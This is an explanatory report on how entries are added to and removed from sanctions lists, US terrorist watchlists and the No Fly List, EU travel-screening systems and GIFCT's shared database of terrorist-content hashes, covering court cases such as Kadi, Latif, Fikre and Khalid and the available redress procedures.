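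The European Commission sent Kadi the UN's summary of reasons, considered his comments and listed him again that November. The second case was therefore about evidence. In July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis. If the listed party contests the reasons, the authority must substantiate them. It may withhold secret material from the listed party, but the judges can ask to see it and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If the authority refuses to show them the material, they must decide without it. Kadi won because the EU had produced no evidence for the allegations he denied.

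The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after a review by an office that had not existed when he first sued. The United States kept him on its own list until November 2014.

### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, 15 months after the first Kadi judgment. One person holds the office and takes instructions from no government. Anyone on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list can apply for removal without a lawyer.

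The Ombudsperson spends six months collecting information from states, then two months (or four, with an extension) in dialogue with the petitioner, usually including an interview. The report to the committee ends with a recommendation based on whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. Someone who supported Al-Qaida in 2003 can therefore succeed by showing a genuine break with it.

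If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, the sanctions continue. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing it, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree within that time to keep them. Consensus is thus required both to add a name and to keep one that the Ombudsperson has recommended removing, so a single member who won't agree to keep the name is normally enough to get it removed.

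There is an exception if the members disagree. Any of them can have the question sent to the full Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The Council has another 60 days to decide, and the sanctions stay in force in the meantime. The 60-day rule also applies when the state that proposed the name asks for its removal. If several states proposed it together, they must all agree to ask.

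The Ombudsperson's results are better documented than OFAC's. *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) reported that the office had accepted 111 petitions since it began. The committee had decided 102 of them after a full review, granting 71 and refusing 31. The granted petitions removed 66 people and 28 organisations from the list. Notices from February and June 2025 (UN, 2025) record two more removals through the office, those of Lionel Dumont and Hajjaj al-Ajmi.

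Yassine Chekkouri's petition for removal, for example, took 14 months. The Ombudsperson sent it to the committee on 23 June 2023, submitted a report ten months later, and presented the report on 21 June 2024. The committee removed Chekkouri on 23 August. An unnamed petitioner lost on 21 June, in a case that had started four weeks before Chekkouri's.

The 70% success rate does not show how much of the list is wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply and some of the 71 may once have belonged on the list. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who was the Ombudsperson at the time, wrote that he did not review the original decision, but that on review there can be too little evidence that the person ever had a link to either group. He did not find this surprising, because the committee lists people without hearing from them.

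The figures also leave out people who never applied. Malanjum received no new petitions in the six months to September 2024 and thought many listed people might not know his office existed. He had begun giving talks in South-East Asia and recruiting lawyers to work without pay.

Even a well-informed petitioner depends on states that may not answer. In the two cases that ended in those six months, seven states did not respond to the Ombudsperson's requests. Some of the states that had proposed names sent detailed information, while others sent only an opinion. The office had 22 standing arrangements with states for access to classified material, but it cannot compel any state to provide it.

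The UN Ombudsperson's office is not fully independent, because the UN Secretariat controls its contracts and budget. In remarks published by the UN (2023), Ombudsperson Richard Malanjum said these arrangements did not fully guarantee the office's independence, although nobody had ever tried to influence him in a case. By 2024 the UN's cash shortage was making it hard to arrange interviews abroad, which he considered essential for judging whether a petitioner was telling the truth.

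Resolution 2734 made one clear improvement by giving petitioners a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's full report, whether they win or lose, instead of a summary. The public still cannot see the reports or the names of petitioners who lost. The office's mandate expires in June 2027 unless the Council renews it.

People on the UN's other lists apply to a different office, the Focal Point for Delisting. The Council strengthened the office's role in 2024, according to the UN (2024). The Focal Point also takes complaints from people mistaken for a party on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list, and that list's committee is supposed to respond within 60 days.

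### Entries that nobody challenges

People who have died cannot petition for removal, and their entries can stay on the list for years. On 21 May 2026 the committee removed seven men, six of whom were already described in their published entries as dead or reportedly dead (UN, 2026). One of the six was Hassan Ghul, an Al-Qaida courier. The committee listed him in March 2012, and a drone reportedly killed him that October. The committee reviewed his entry in 2021 and kept it for another four and a half years.

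These entries can cause trouble for living people with similar names. One of the seven was for Mohammed Tufail, a Pakistani national born in 1930. It listed no place of birth, passport number or address. Both of his names are common, so a bank could easily have had to investigate a customer who matched a man reportedly dead.

The committee does have a procedure for finding such entries. Every year its expert monitoring team must compile the entries for people who are reportedly dead and organisations that no longer exist, along with entries that lack enough identifying details or that nobody has reviewed for three years. The committee then decides whether each should stay. Some caution about removing the dead is reasonable because their frozen assets might pass to others on the list, which resolution 2734 asks states to prevent, but this hardly explains a delay of 13 years.

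A listing can also end for political reasons. The UN (2026) announced on 27 February 2026 that the committee had removed the Al-Nusrah Front, an armed group that began as Al-Qaida's branch in Syria. Its former leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had taken power in Damascus 14 months earlier.

### Going to court in Europe

The Kadi judgments gave people on the EU's own lists a strong precedent for challenging their listing. They can ask the Council to reconsider, or sue in the General Court, normally within about two months of the listing. The court examines the evidence and can annul the listing, but the Council can then list the person again with better reasons.

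A successful court challenge may also come too late to unfreeze a person's assets. In April 2024 the General Court annulled the listings of Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven, two shareholders in the Russian conglomerate Alfa Group, for the period from February 2022 to March 2023. By then, the Council had renewed both listings several times. The judgment did not cover the later renewals, so both men's assets stayed frozen.

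In Britain, a listed person first asks the minister to revoke the listing and can then go to court. Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, did so after the government listed him in March 2022 over his ties to the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich and his past directorship of the mining company Evraz. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court rejected his challenge by four votes to one. The majority said that courts must judge for themselves whether a freeze is proportionate, but should give ministers wide latitude in deciding what will put pressure on Russia. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, did not think the government had shown how freezing Shvidler's assets would create that pressure.

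### Is fast listing worth the cost to fairness?

Governments have good reasons to list people without a hearing. Money can leave an account in minutes, and a target who receives notice will move it. Intelligence agencies may refuse to share what they know if the target will see it. If listing required proof at trial, few people would be on the list, and most of them would already be in prison. Governments also point out that a freeze is not a punishment, because it takes away nobody's liberty and in principle the property still belongs to its owner. OFAC says that sanctions aim to change behaviour, and that they are effective partly because it is willing to remove people from the list.

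Critics object on due-process grounds to how people are treated once they are listed. A listed person can lose a bank account, a business and the right to travel for ten years, even though the measures are called preventative. To challenge the listing, they often have to prove a negative, against evidence that may be secret, before the same office that made the decision. The UN allows exceptions for food, rent, medicine and legal fees, but a government or the committee must approve them.

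The need for speed justifies acting before a hearing but not waiting years to hold one, and the Kadi judgments made the same distinction. The secrecy argument is harder to dismiss, because disclosing some evidence would expose a source. But the Ombudsperson's arrangements and the EU court's procedure both let someone independent see such evidence without showing it to the listed party. How closely a judge should question a government's view that a listing is useful remains in dispute. The judges in Shvidler's case disagreed about this, and more evidence about him would not have settled it.

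### Companies that no list names

Banks must also block some companies that are not on the list. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if listed parties own at least half of it. The block applies "by operation of law", in the words of *OFAC RPPR 31 CFR 501.807*, a commentary on the delisting regulation, so OFAC does not have to investigate the company or know it exists.

Stakes held by different listed parties are added together. If two listed men who have never met each own 25% of a shipping firm, the firm is blocked. Indirect ownership also counts, and the rule applies to each company in the chain in turn. If a listed man owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of the shipping firm, his economic share of the firm is only 30%. The firm is still blocked, because his 60% stake makes the holding company a blocked party, and the holding company owns 50% of the firm.

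Name-matching software cannot find such a firm, because its name is not on the list. The bank also needs ownership records, and these may be out of date or name nominees who hold shares for someone else. In effect, the job of working out which companies meet the inclusion criteria has moved from the list keeper to the bank.

If the listed man sells enough shares to bring his stake below half, in a sale wholly outside the United States, the firm becomes unblocked without a petition. He may still run it, because OFAC's rule counts only ownership, not control. British and EU rules also consider control, so a bank in London might have to freeze the firm's account even when a bank in New York does not. OFAC advises people who plan to transfer assets to get off the list to coordinate with it first, because the transfer could expose them or the buyer to sanctions.

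When OFAC has listed a company by name, it can ask for more than the sale of a sanctioned owner's stake before removing the company. In April 2018 it listed the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska together with EN+, in which he held about 70%, and the aluminium producer Rusal, which EN+ controlled. It removed the two companies in January 2019, after Deripaska had cut his stake in EN+ below 45% and the companies had accepted new directors and continuing audits. Deripaska stayed on the list.

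### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court over its investigations of American and Israeli personnel. The government listed the prosecutor, Karim Khan, first. By the end of the year it had listed eleven officials, eight of them judges, but not the court itself.

The order forbids Americans and American companies to provide funds, goods or services to a listed official, or for that official's benefit. The United States listed Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, in August 2025. He told *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. All four companies are American and had little choice without a licence from OFAC, though people often cite these cases as over-compliance.

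Microsoft's case is less clear. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost his Microsoft e-mail account. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected from its services. The order forbade services to Khan, even though his account was part of the court's system, but it did not require Microsoft to cut off the court itself, which was not on the list.

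Some banks outside the United States went further than the order directly required. The Associated Press reported that Khan's accounts in Britain had been blocked, and Guillou said some European banks were closing the accounts of listed officials. Britain and the EU had not sanctioned these officials, and American law does not generally govern a payment in pounds between two people in Britain. But the order also lets the US government list anyone who materially assists a listed official, and a bank that needs access to dollars would lose far more by being listed than by giving up one judge's business.

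Some charities had also stopped working with the court, according to the Associated Press, and the leaders of one no longer answered e-mails from its officials. A lawyer could reasonably worry that helping the prosecutor's office would count as a service to the prosecutor, even though most of the court's officials were not on the list and the order does not mention replying to e-mails. Two American human rights advocates who had stopped their own work with the court sued. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from penalising them under the order, finding that the order probably violated their freedom of speech.

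The listed officials can petition OFAC for removal like anyone else, but neither of the two grounds suits them well. They did the work for which the government listed them, so a mistake of fact is hard to show. A judge could show changed circumstances only by leaving the court or giving up the cases at issue. An earlier set of American sanctions on the court's officials ended in April 2021, when President Biden revoked the order behind them.

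## How does someone get on and off a no-fly list or travel watchlist?

The US government keeps its terrorist watchlist secret. Unlike a company whose payment fails, which can look itself up on OFAC's published list, a traveller who cannot get a boarding pass has no public list to check. The No Fly List is one part of the watchlist, and most people on the rest of it may still fly, though often after a longer search.

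### How an entry gets onto the watchlist

US intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate people for the lists, and allied governments can too. The Threat Screening Center, a joint body that the FBI runs, accepts or rejects each nomination. It was called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025, and most of the court cases use the older name.

Nominations reach the Center by two routes, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (August 2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Only the FBI can nominate someone over purely domestic terrorism. Nominations over international terrorism go first to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified database of suspects and the intelligence about them. That database held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's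 *The Terrorist Watchlist*.

The inclusion criteria require "reasonable suspicion" that the person has engaged, is engaging, or intends to engage in terrorism, or in preparing or aiding it. The suspicion must rest on specific information, not a hunch, but the person doesn't have to be charged with a crime. The entry also needs enough identifying detail for a screener to recognise the right person.

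To go on the No Fly List, a person must meet that standard and also pose at least one of four threats:

- terrorism against an aircraft or aviation security
- domestic terrorism against the US homeland
- international terrorism against US government facilities or staff abroad
- any violent act of terrorism that the person is "operationally capable" of carrying out

The fourth criterion is the broadest, because the threat does not have to involve an aircraft or a particular target. The government relied on it for both men in the most recent court cases.

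The Center divides the watchlist into parts, which have different standards and effects. GAO describes the effects on US citizens and permanent residents.

| Part of the watchlist | Standard | Possible effects | Does the government tell the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion and one of the four threats | No flights to, from, within or over the US | Yes, if they complain after an airline refuses them |
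| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion and further secret criteria | Closer searches, perhaps an air marshal on the flight | No |
| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | May be the same as for the Selectee List | No |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Reasonable suspicion | Permanent residents may lose a citizenship application or be refused entry | No |
| Watchlist exceptions | A connection to a suspect, without reasonable suspicion | Citizens may lose fast-track airport screening; permanent residents may face closer immigration checks | No |

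The Center sends each agency the parts of the watchlist that it needs. The State Department uses them for visas and passports, border officers for arriving travellers, and the TSA for airline passengers. State and local police can see entries through an FBI database, which contains identifying details but not the intelligence behind an entry, so officers have to act on entries without being able to judge whether they are right. If a driver matches an entry, the FBI tells the officer to approach with caution, call the Center and not reveal the match.

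### How many people are on it?

The Center does not publish the size of the watchlist, and counts from other sources vary. CBS News reported a Senate committee's figures of 150,000 names in 2004 and about 1.8 million in November 2022. CBS's investigation put the total at about 2 million a year later. The latest official count comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. It found more than a million people on the list in 2024, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*.

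A clean-up may explain part of the drop. According to Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023), the FBI told CBS that it had begun to require more identifying information for new entries and would remove older entries that lacked it. But the counts come from different sources and may not measure the same thing.

Officials also told CBS that the list contained people who should probably come off it and the Center lacked the staff to audit every file regularly. Americans' entries get more attention, because the Center is supposed to review them twice a year. GAO recommended that the Center start monitoring whether it does so.

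### What a complaint achieves

In 2019, Saad bin Khalid, a US citizen of Pakistani descent, was not allowed to board a flight from Pakistan to the United States. Airport staff had searched him closely since 2012, when FBI agents questioned him, at age 16 or 17, about his contacts in Pakistan. He complained to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP), which the TSA runs for the Department of Homeland Security. In *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*, Judge Pillard (2026) describes what happened next.

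The TSA first asks the Center whether the traveller is on the list. About 98% of complaints end at this step, because the traveller has no connection to any entry. Some of these travellers had been falsely matched to an entry, so the TSA puts them on its Cleared List and gives them a seven-digit number to enter when they book a flight. Border officers keep a separate record of travellers they have mistaken for someone else. Both records work like the banks' lists of cleared customers.

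Because Khalid was on the No Fly List, the TSA confirmed this by letter and offered him more information, which he requested. In January 2022, at least two years after the refused flight, he received an unclassified summary of the reasons. The government had concerns about his "association with a known terrorist organization" and about his candour when the FBI asked what he had done in Pakistan between 2008, when he was about 12, and 2012.

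His lawyer replied that Khalid had been a minor, had answered truthfully as far as he could remember, and had no ties to terrorists. Khalid probably could have said little else, because the accusation was general and named no trip or meeting for him to explain. The Center recommended keeping him on the list, and in June 2022 the TSA's Administrator, who makes the final decision, agreed.

Someone on the wider watchlist gets less than this. If an American on the Selectee List complains about constant searches, the Center reviews the entry and may remove it. But the reply need not reveal whether there was ever an entry, and may state only that the government has made any necessary changes to its records. A freedom of information request usually brings a refusal to confirm or deny, and inquiries from members of Congress on someone's behalf go to TRIP or the Center's redress office.

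Only US citizens and permanent residents can use the later stages, which include a letter of reasons and an appeal to the Administrator. The great majority of people on the watchlist are neither.

### How often do complaints succeed?

GAO counted roughly 20,000 complaints from Americans and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned the watchlist. Of these, 21 came from people whom the government had mistaken for someone on the list. The other 268 came from people who were on it, and the Center removed 88 of them, about a third, and moved nine to a less restrictive part.

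Like the UN Ombudsperson's results, this rate does not show how much of the whole list is wrong. Still, these people were on a list the Center was already supposed to review twice a year. GAO's figures do not show how many would have been removed if they had not complained.

Few people reach the later stages. During those 22 months, nine people asked why they were on the No Fly List. By the end, the Center had downgraded one of them and the other eight were still waiting. One person appealed to the Administrator and lost. GAO does not name this person, but Khalid lost his appeal during the same period.

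The redress process had no overall deadline, but a lawsuit can speed it up. When someone who has complained to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP) also sues, the Terrorist Screening Center's redress office gives the agencies involved ten days to send any information that might change the entry. People who can afford a lawyer may therefore get a quicker review than people who use only TRIP, the procedure meant for everyone.

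In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies in a non-public version of its report. It recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center review its nominations of Americans every year, set time limits for removing or changing their records, and obtain fresh information when someone appeals the loss of a job credential or other benefit because of the list. It also recommended that the agencies agree on deadlines for handling complaints and that each monitor whether it meets its own. All seven agencies agreed with the recommendations addressed to them. By August 2025, they had completed one of the 24, which called for Homeland Security's intelligence office to monitor its response times.

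### The wrong box

The first no-fly case to reach trial was about a mistake on a form. In November 2004 an FBI agent nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, for several watchlists. He was supposed to tick the lists she should not be on, but he read the form the other way round and accidentally put her on the No Fly List.

In January 2005 police handcuffed Ibrahim at San Francisco airport and held her for about two hours. Officials let her fly to Malaysia the next day, but the government then revoked her student visa. She sued in 2006. The government fought the case for years and argued that much of the evidence was secret. The agent discovered his mistake only when lawyers questioned him under oath in September 2013, almost nine years after he made it.

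Judge William Alsup ruled for Ibrahim in January 2014. He ordered the government to trace the mistake through its records, correct them, and tell her that she was no longer on the No Fly List. The case established that a court could order the correction of a wrong entry, even for a foreigner living abroad. But the government had conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat, so the judge did not have to decide what happens when the government still suspects the person. Ibrahim had also filed a complaint, but the reply disclosed neither her status nor the reason for it.

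### A right to reasons

Such replies were standard until 13 US citizens and permanent residents challenged them in Oregon. In June 2014, in *Latif v. Holder*, Judge Anna Brown ruled that the procedure violated their right to due process because they could not correct a mistake if the government would not tell them that they were on the list or why.

The government responded in 2015 by creating the procedure that Khalid later used and moving the final decision from the Center to the TSA's Administrator. An appeals court upheld the new procedure in the same litigation in 2019, so *Latif* secured a right to notice and, where possible, a summary of the reasons, but not a right to see the evidence. It did not help people on the other parts of the watchlist.

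In *Elhady v. Kable*, 23 US citizens tried to extend the right to the whole watchlist. They won at first, in September 2019, when Judge Anthony Trenga ruled that citizens on the list had no adequate way to challenge their status, according to Lawfare's summary of the decision.

In March 2021 a three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit unanimously reversed that ruling in *Elhady v. Kable*. The judges held that the government did not owe the plaintiffs more procedure because the harm to each of them was small. They reasoned that airport delays of about an hour were much like those other travellers face, and that nobody has a constitutional right to a particular means of transport. They also found that the plaintiffs' reputations had not suffered in a way that the Constitution protects, because the government does not publicly disclose who is on the list, and that the plaintiffs had not shown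 they lost jobs or licences as a result of being listed.

*Elhady Reversed*, an essay in the George Washington Law Review's online edition, argues that courts which routinely defer on national security play down both the harm and the risk of mistakes. The objection has some force when it comes to proof, because people who don't know whether they are on a list will struggle to show that they lost a job because of it. But the judges were applying an established test, and two other appeals courts had already upheld the watchlist.

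### Does removal end a lawsuit?

Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. He says two FBI agents there told him he was on the No Fly List, questioned him about his mosque in Portland, Oregon, and offered to help him get off the list if he became an informant. He refused. According to his lawsuit, the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. Unable to fly home, he went to Sweden and sued from there.

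The government removed Fikre from the list in 2016 and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that nothing remained to decide. It later stated that he would not go back on the list "based on the currently available information".

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the government cannot end a lawsuit over a no-fly listing simply by taking the person who sued off the list. The government had to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat the conduct Fikre complained of. Its statement covered what he had already done, but the government could still list him again if he did something similar in future. The Court did not decide whether Fikre's listing had been lawful, and it noted that the facts might turn out differently from his account.

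Saadiq Long, a US citizen who served almost 11 years in the Air Force, benefited the next year. He had been refused a flight from the Middle East in 2012, and he sued in 2015. The government eventually told him that he had taken part in training that might make him a threat, and that Turkish authorities had arrested him near the Syrian border in November 2015 (Rushing and Gregory, 2025, *Saadiq Long v. Pamela Bondi*). The arrest came three years after the refused flight, so it cannot explain why the government first listed him. The reasons the government gives people may therefore justify keeping them on the list without explaining why they were added.

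The Center took Long off the No Fly List in 2020 but kept him on the wider watchlist. While working as a truck driver in Oklahoma, he applied for two federal credentials, one for secure facilities and one for carrying hazardous materials. The TSA delayed both applications and, in May 2025, made preliminary decisions to refuse them. City police had also stopped him five times within about two months.

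In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit (2025) revived his case. Under *Fikre*, his No Fly claims could continue. He could also challenge his place on the watchlist, because he had plausibly alleged that it made him lose the credentials, a concrete loss of the kind the *Elhady* plaintiffs had failed to prove. The judges did not accept that sharing his status with police was an injury in itself, since the government had not made that status public. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether either listing was justified.

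Removal from the list can still end a narrower lawsuit. In *Moharam v. TSA*, also in 2025, another appeals court dismissed a man's petition after the Center delisted him, because he had asked the court only to reverse the TSA's order.

### The two Khalid decisions

On 14 April 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Khalid in two cases he had brought, one about the No Fly List and the other about the wider watchlist.

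Writing for a unanimous court in the No Fly case, Judge Pillard held that Khalid had no fundamental right to travel by aeroplane and that earlier decisions had already found the complaints procedure adequate. The court allowed the government to submit part of its evidence for the judges alone to read. After reviewing this secret material, it concluded that the Administrator had enough reason to keep Khalid on the list. The court applied a "highly deferential" standard, asking whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence, not whether Khalid was in fact dangerous.

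The second case split the court, and Henderson and Pillard (2026) wrote opposing opinions in *Khalid v. Blanche*. The case is difficult because two agencies divide the work. The Center alone controls the watchlist, and people normally challenge its decisions in a district court. The TSA's Administrator decides No Fly appeals, and only an appeals court can set those decisions aside.

Judge Karen Henderson reasoned that if a district court took Khalid off the watchlist, he would automatically come off the No Fly List too. That would undo the Administrator's order, which a district court has no power to do. Khalid first had to win his No Fly case in the appeals court, and he had just lost it.

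Pillard dissented. She argued that an order to remove Khalid from the watchlist would bind the Center, and that the law protects TSA orders only from direct review, not from becoming irrelevant. She also disputed that the appeals court had, in effect, already examined the watchlist entry. The TSA sees the file assembled for the complaint, while the Center may hold more evidence, some of which could help Khalid. Under the majority's reading, neither court could review his claim that the Center had wrongly put him on the watchlist.

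In Khalid's challenge to his No Fly List placement, three judges read the secret record and could have ruled for him. The campaign group Papers, Please! says the two decisions denied him any meaningful review, which is too strong for that placement but fairer for his watchlist entry. Almost five years after he sued in 2021, no court had decided whether that entry was justified.

Both judges thought Khalid could bring a new case at once against the Center's latest decision, as long as he did not start another TRIP complaint, because each review of an entry produces a new decision that replaces the old one. Pillard called the period in which the majority's rule would block a claim "inevitably brief" because reviews are due twice a year. That depends on the Center carrying them out on time, which GAO had found reason to want monitored. Awkwardly, the rule also means that a traveller who takes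 a complaint all the way to the Administrator can temporarily lose access to the district court by doing so.

### The government's reasons

The government says that telling people they are on the watchlist could expose its sources and methods, and that a suspect who knew could change behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. For the same reasons, it will not warn people before adding them to the list. It also argues that no other security measure can stop every attack, and that one missed passenger could kill hundreds of people. According to The Republic, Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who wrote the *Elhady* reversal, said the programme was meant to stop those who would inflict "irretrievable loss".

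These reasons are stronger for some entries than for others. An airline's refusal already alerts a person on the No Fly List, so a letter confirming the listing reveals little more. Someone on the Selectee List can still fly and might assume the extra searches are random, so a letter could reveal more. The government's practice since 2015 roughly follows this distinction. As with sanctions, however, the need for speed does not explain the long wait for a review afterwards.

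### Two European rules

European Union law requires some checks before a watchlist entry can affect anyone. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is an online permit for visitors who do not need a visa. The 2018 law that created it also set up a watchlist of people suspected of terrorism or other serious crimes, or expected on reasonable grounds to commit them. Member states and Europol, the EU's police agency, add the entries.

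Before adding an entry, the agency must determine whether the information is adequate, accurate and important enough, and assess how many applications the entry would send to officials for manual checking. The second requirement makes the agency consider false matches in advance. If it knew little more about a suspect than a common surname, for example, it would have to consider how many innocent applicants the entry would delay. After adding an entry, the agency must review it at least once a year.

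After a match, an official has to examine the application, so refusal is not automatic. Anyone refused must receive the grounds and can appeal. After several delays, the EU scheduled ETIAS to start in the last quarter of 2026, so there is little or no evidence yet of how well agencies carry out these duties.

The other rule, a 2016 directive on passenger data, requires airlines to send booking details to a police unit in each member state. The unit's software compares them with databases of wanted people and with profiles of suspicious travel. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and in June 2022 the EU Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly (case C-817/19).

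The Court required a person to review every automated match before the unit passes it on for action. Reviewers must follow clear and objective criteria, and their conclusion prevails if they disagree with the software. European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showed that at least five out of six people the software flagged turned out, on review, to be false matches. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement, partly because it might be impossible to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger.

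American analysts also check possible matches before the TSA confirms them. The two systems differ more in what a passenger can later contest. The EU ruling entitles passengers to enough information about how the criteria work to decide whether to sue. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger, unless state security requires secrecy. In Khalid's case, the American judges saw the secret part of the TSA's file, but he and his lawyers did not.

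## Who decides what goes into the shared database of terrorist content?

Technology companies decide what goes into the shared database of terrorist images and videos, whereas governments decide who goes on sanctions lists and travel watchlists. The database belongs to GIFCT, an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Any member company with access to the database can add an entry.

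### How companies share a hash

Suppose a moderator at a video site finds a film of an execution by Islamic State. If the company decides that the film meets GIFCT's inclusion criteria, it computes a hash of the film and adds it to the database, with labels for the file type, the group and the behaviour involved. It doesn't share the film or anything about the user who posted it. The process described in GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* includes no check by another company or by GIFCT's staff before the hash is added.

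If someone uploads the same film to another member's site and it matches, that site applies its own rules. It might delete the film, or leave it up because a news channel posted it.

GIFCT explains that the database accepts both perceptual hashes and cryptographic ones such as SHA-256. Any change to a file changes its cryptographic hash, so a cryptographic hash finds only exact copies.

### From the UN list to labels for behaviour

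Basing the original criteria on the UN's sanctions list for ISIL and Al-Qaida meant the companies did not have to agree on a definition of terrorism, but it also left out violent movements with no connection to either group.

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He was not on the UN list, so his video fell outside the database's criteria. GIFCT created a separate label for it and later a procedure for other attacks. Under that procedure, the attacker's footage had to show killing or attempted killing, and GIFCT had to expect it to go viral. In the two years after Christchurch, only the attacks in Halle, Germany, and Glendale, Arizona, met that threshold, according to GIFCT (2021). By the end of 2025, the database had labels for 13 attacks.

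GIFCT regarded attackers' videos and material tied to the UN list as "a limited subset" of terrorist material. In February 2021, it began consulting experts on how to rely less on a single list (GIFCT, 2021). After the consultation, it extended the database's criteria to cover attackers' manifestos, PDFs with a group's branding, and web addresses that lead to such material.

The criteria published by GIFCT (2022) set several conditions for material from a group:

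- The producer is not an official government body.
- The material carries a visible sign of the group or its ideology, such as a logo or slogan.
- The group's core ideology advocates hatred of people because of a protected characteristic.

The first condition excludes a national army, so a film that soldiers made of their own massacre would not qualify.

Members can now label a hash with a group on the UN list, with a particular attack, or with the kind of behaviour involved. GIFCT describes this as a move from a narrow list to a more flexible framework based on behaviour. The flexibility also leaves more to the judgement of whoever adds the entry, because a moderator can look up whether a group is on the UN list but has to decide whether a video glorifies terrorism.

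### What the database contains

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, and about 92% of them had a behavioural label. The numbers in the last column are estimates based on those two figures.

| Behaviour | Share of hashes with a behavioural label | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Glorifying terrorist acts | 75.62% | 1.7 million |
| Graphic violence from an attack | 16.02% | 350,000 |
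| Recruitment and instruction | 6.29% | 140,000 |
| Imminent and credible threats | 2.07% | 46,000 |

Context matters a great deal in the largest category. A clip that glorifies an attack when posted on a group's own channel may be evidence when shown in a lecture or a news report. Tech Against Terrorism, which runs its own terrorist content database, says material needs careful verification partly because its meaning depends on context. It also notes that databases of terrorist content are generally small compared with those for child abuse images.

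The 2.4 million hashes represent only about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Each item has about six hashes on average, probably because people edit and re-save videos to avoid detection and members hash the new versions. The attackers' footage of one killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for 119,764 hashes, about 5% of the database. Extending the database to manifestos has added very little by comparison.

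GIFCT's transparency report for 2024 (GIFCT, 2025) had also counted about 408,000 distinct items. The total number of hashes then grew by about 123,500 in a year. Most of the growth probably came from new versions of known material, although removals could also have offset newly found items.

### Does sharing a hash lead to automatic removal?

GIFCT says that adding a hash "does not prompt any direct or automatic action" on another member's platform. Its diagram of the process shows that member sending a match to a human reviewer before acting.

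The claim is accurate about the database, which cannot delete anything from a member's site. But GIFCT lets each member decide how to use the hashes, so a member could set its software to remove every match without review. A new hash would then cause automatic removals on that site.

The disclosures required of GIFCT members do not show how often they remove posts automatically after a match with a shared hash. To join, a company must publish regular transparency reports with the number of takedowns "in general", but it does not have to say how many began with a shared hash or how many a person reviewed. Meta, a founding member, has automatically removed posts that matched images in its own internal bank. That bank is separate from GIFCT's database, so this does not prove that Meta treats GIFCT's hashes the same way.

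Small companies have a stronger reason to skip the review, because they have few moderators of their own and so gain most from someone else's judgement. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups, warns in *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* that smaller platforms are also less able to review the signals others share with them.

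### Correcting a wrong entry

The company that submitted a hash is the one that removes it. Other members can record their disagreement with the entry and comment on how severe the content is, as GIFCT's *Insight* on advances in hashing explains. Participating members can see this feedback, so a careful company could ignore a disputed hash even if the submitter leaves it in place.

At the end of 2025, only about 2% of hashes, or roughly 48,000, had any feedback. GIFCT reports that the vast majority of that feedback was agreement. This agreement is weak evidence that the database is accurate, because no second company had recorded an opinion on the other 98%.

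GIFCT gives four reasons why a company might remove a hash it submitted. The company may decide on review that the entry does not fit the criteria, or it may reconsider the entry after feedback from another member. Terrorist groups may have changed how they use the material. The company may also no longer have the original file.

Each company deletes originals after a period it sets itself, to comply with privacy law. It may then remove the hash, but GIFCT does not describe this as a duty. If the hash stays, the company can no longer check it against the original, and neither can GIFCT, because it does not store members' files.

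A new match can sometimes make such an entry checkable again. If a cryptographic hash matches, the upload is for practical purposes the same file as the original, so reviewing the upload also checks the entry. A perceptual hash gives less certainty. If it matches a harmless holiday photograph, the reviewer cannot tell whether someone hashed that photograph by mistake or the software confused it with real propaganda. The hash would need to be removed only in the first case.

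The four reasons do not include a change in the UN list, so they did not require a company to review its hashes of the Al-Nusrah Front's old videos when the UN delisted the group in February 2026. A company could still have treated the delisting as a change of context and reviewed them.

### Can a user complain to GIFCT?

When a platform removes a user's upload after a match, the user has no formal way to raise it with GIFCT. GIFCT's *FAQs* direct questions about specific content to the member companies, because GIFCT has only the hashes. GIFCT offers a general e-mail address but describes no procedure for challenging an entry, and the user cannot look up the entry.

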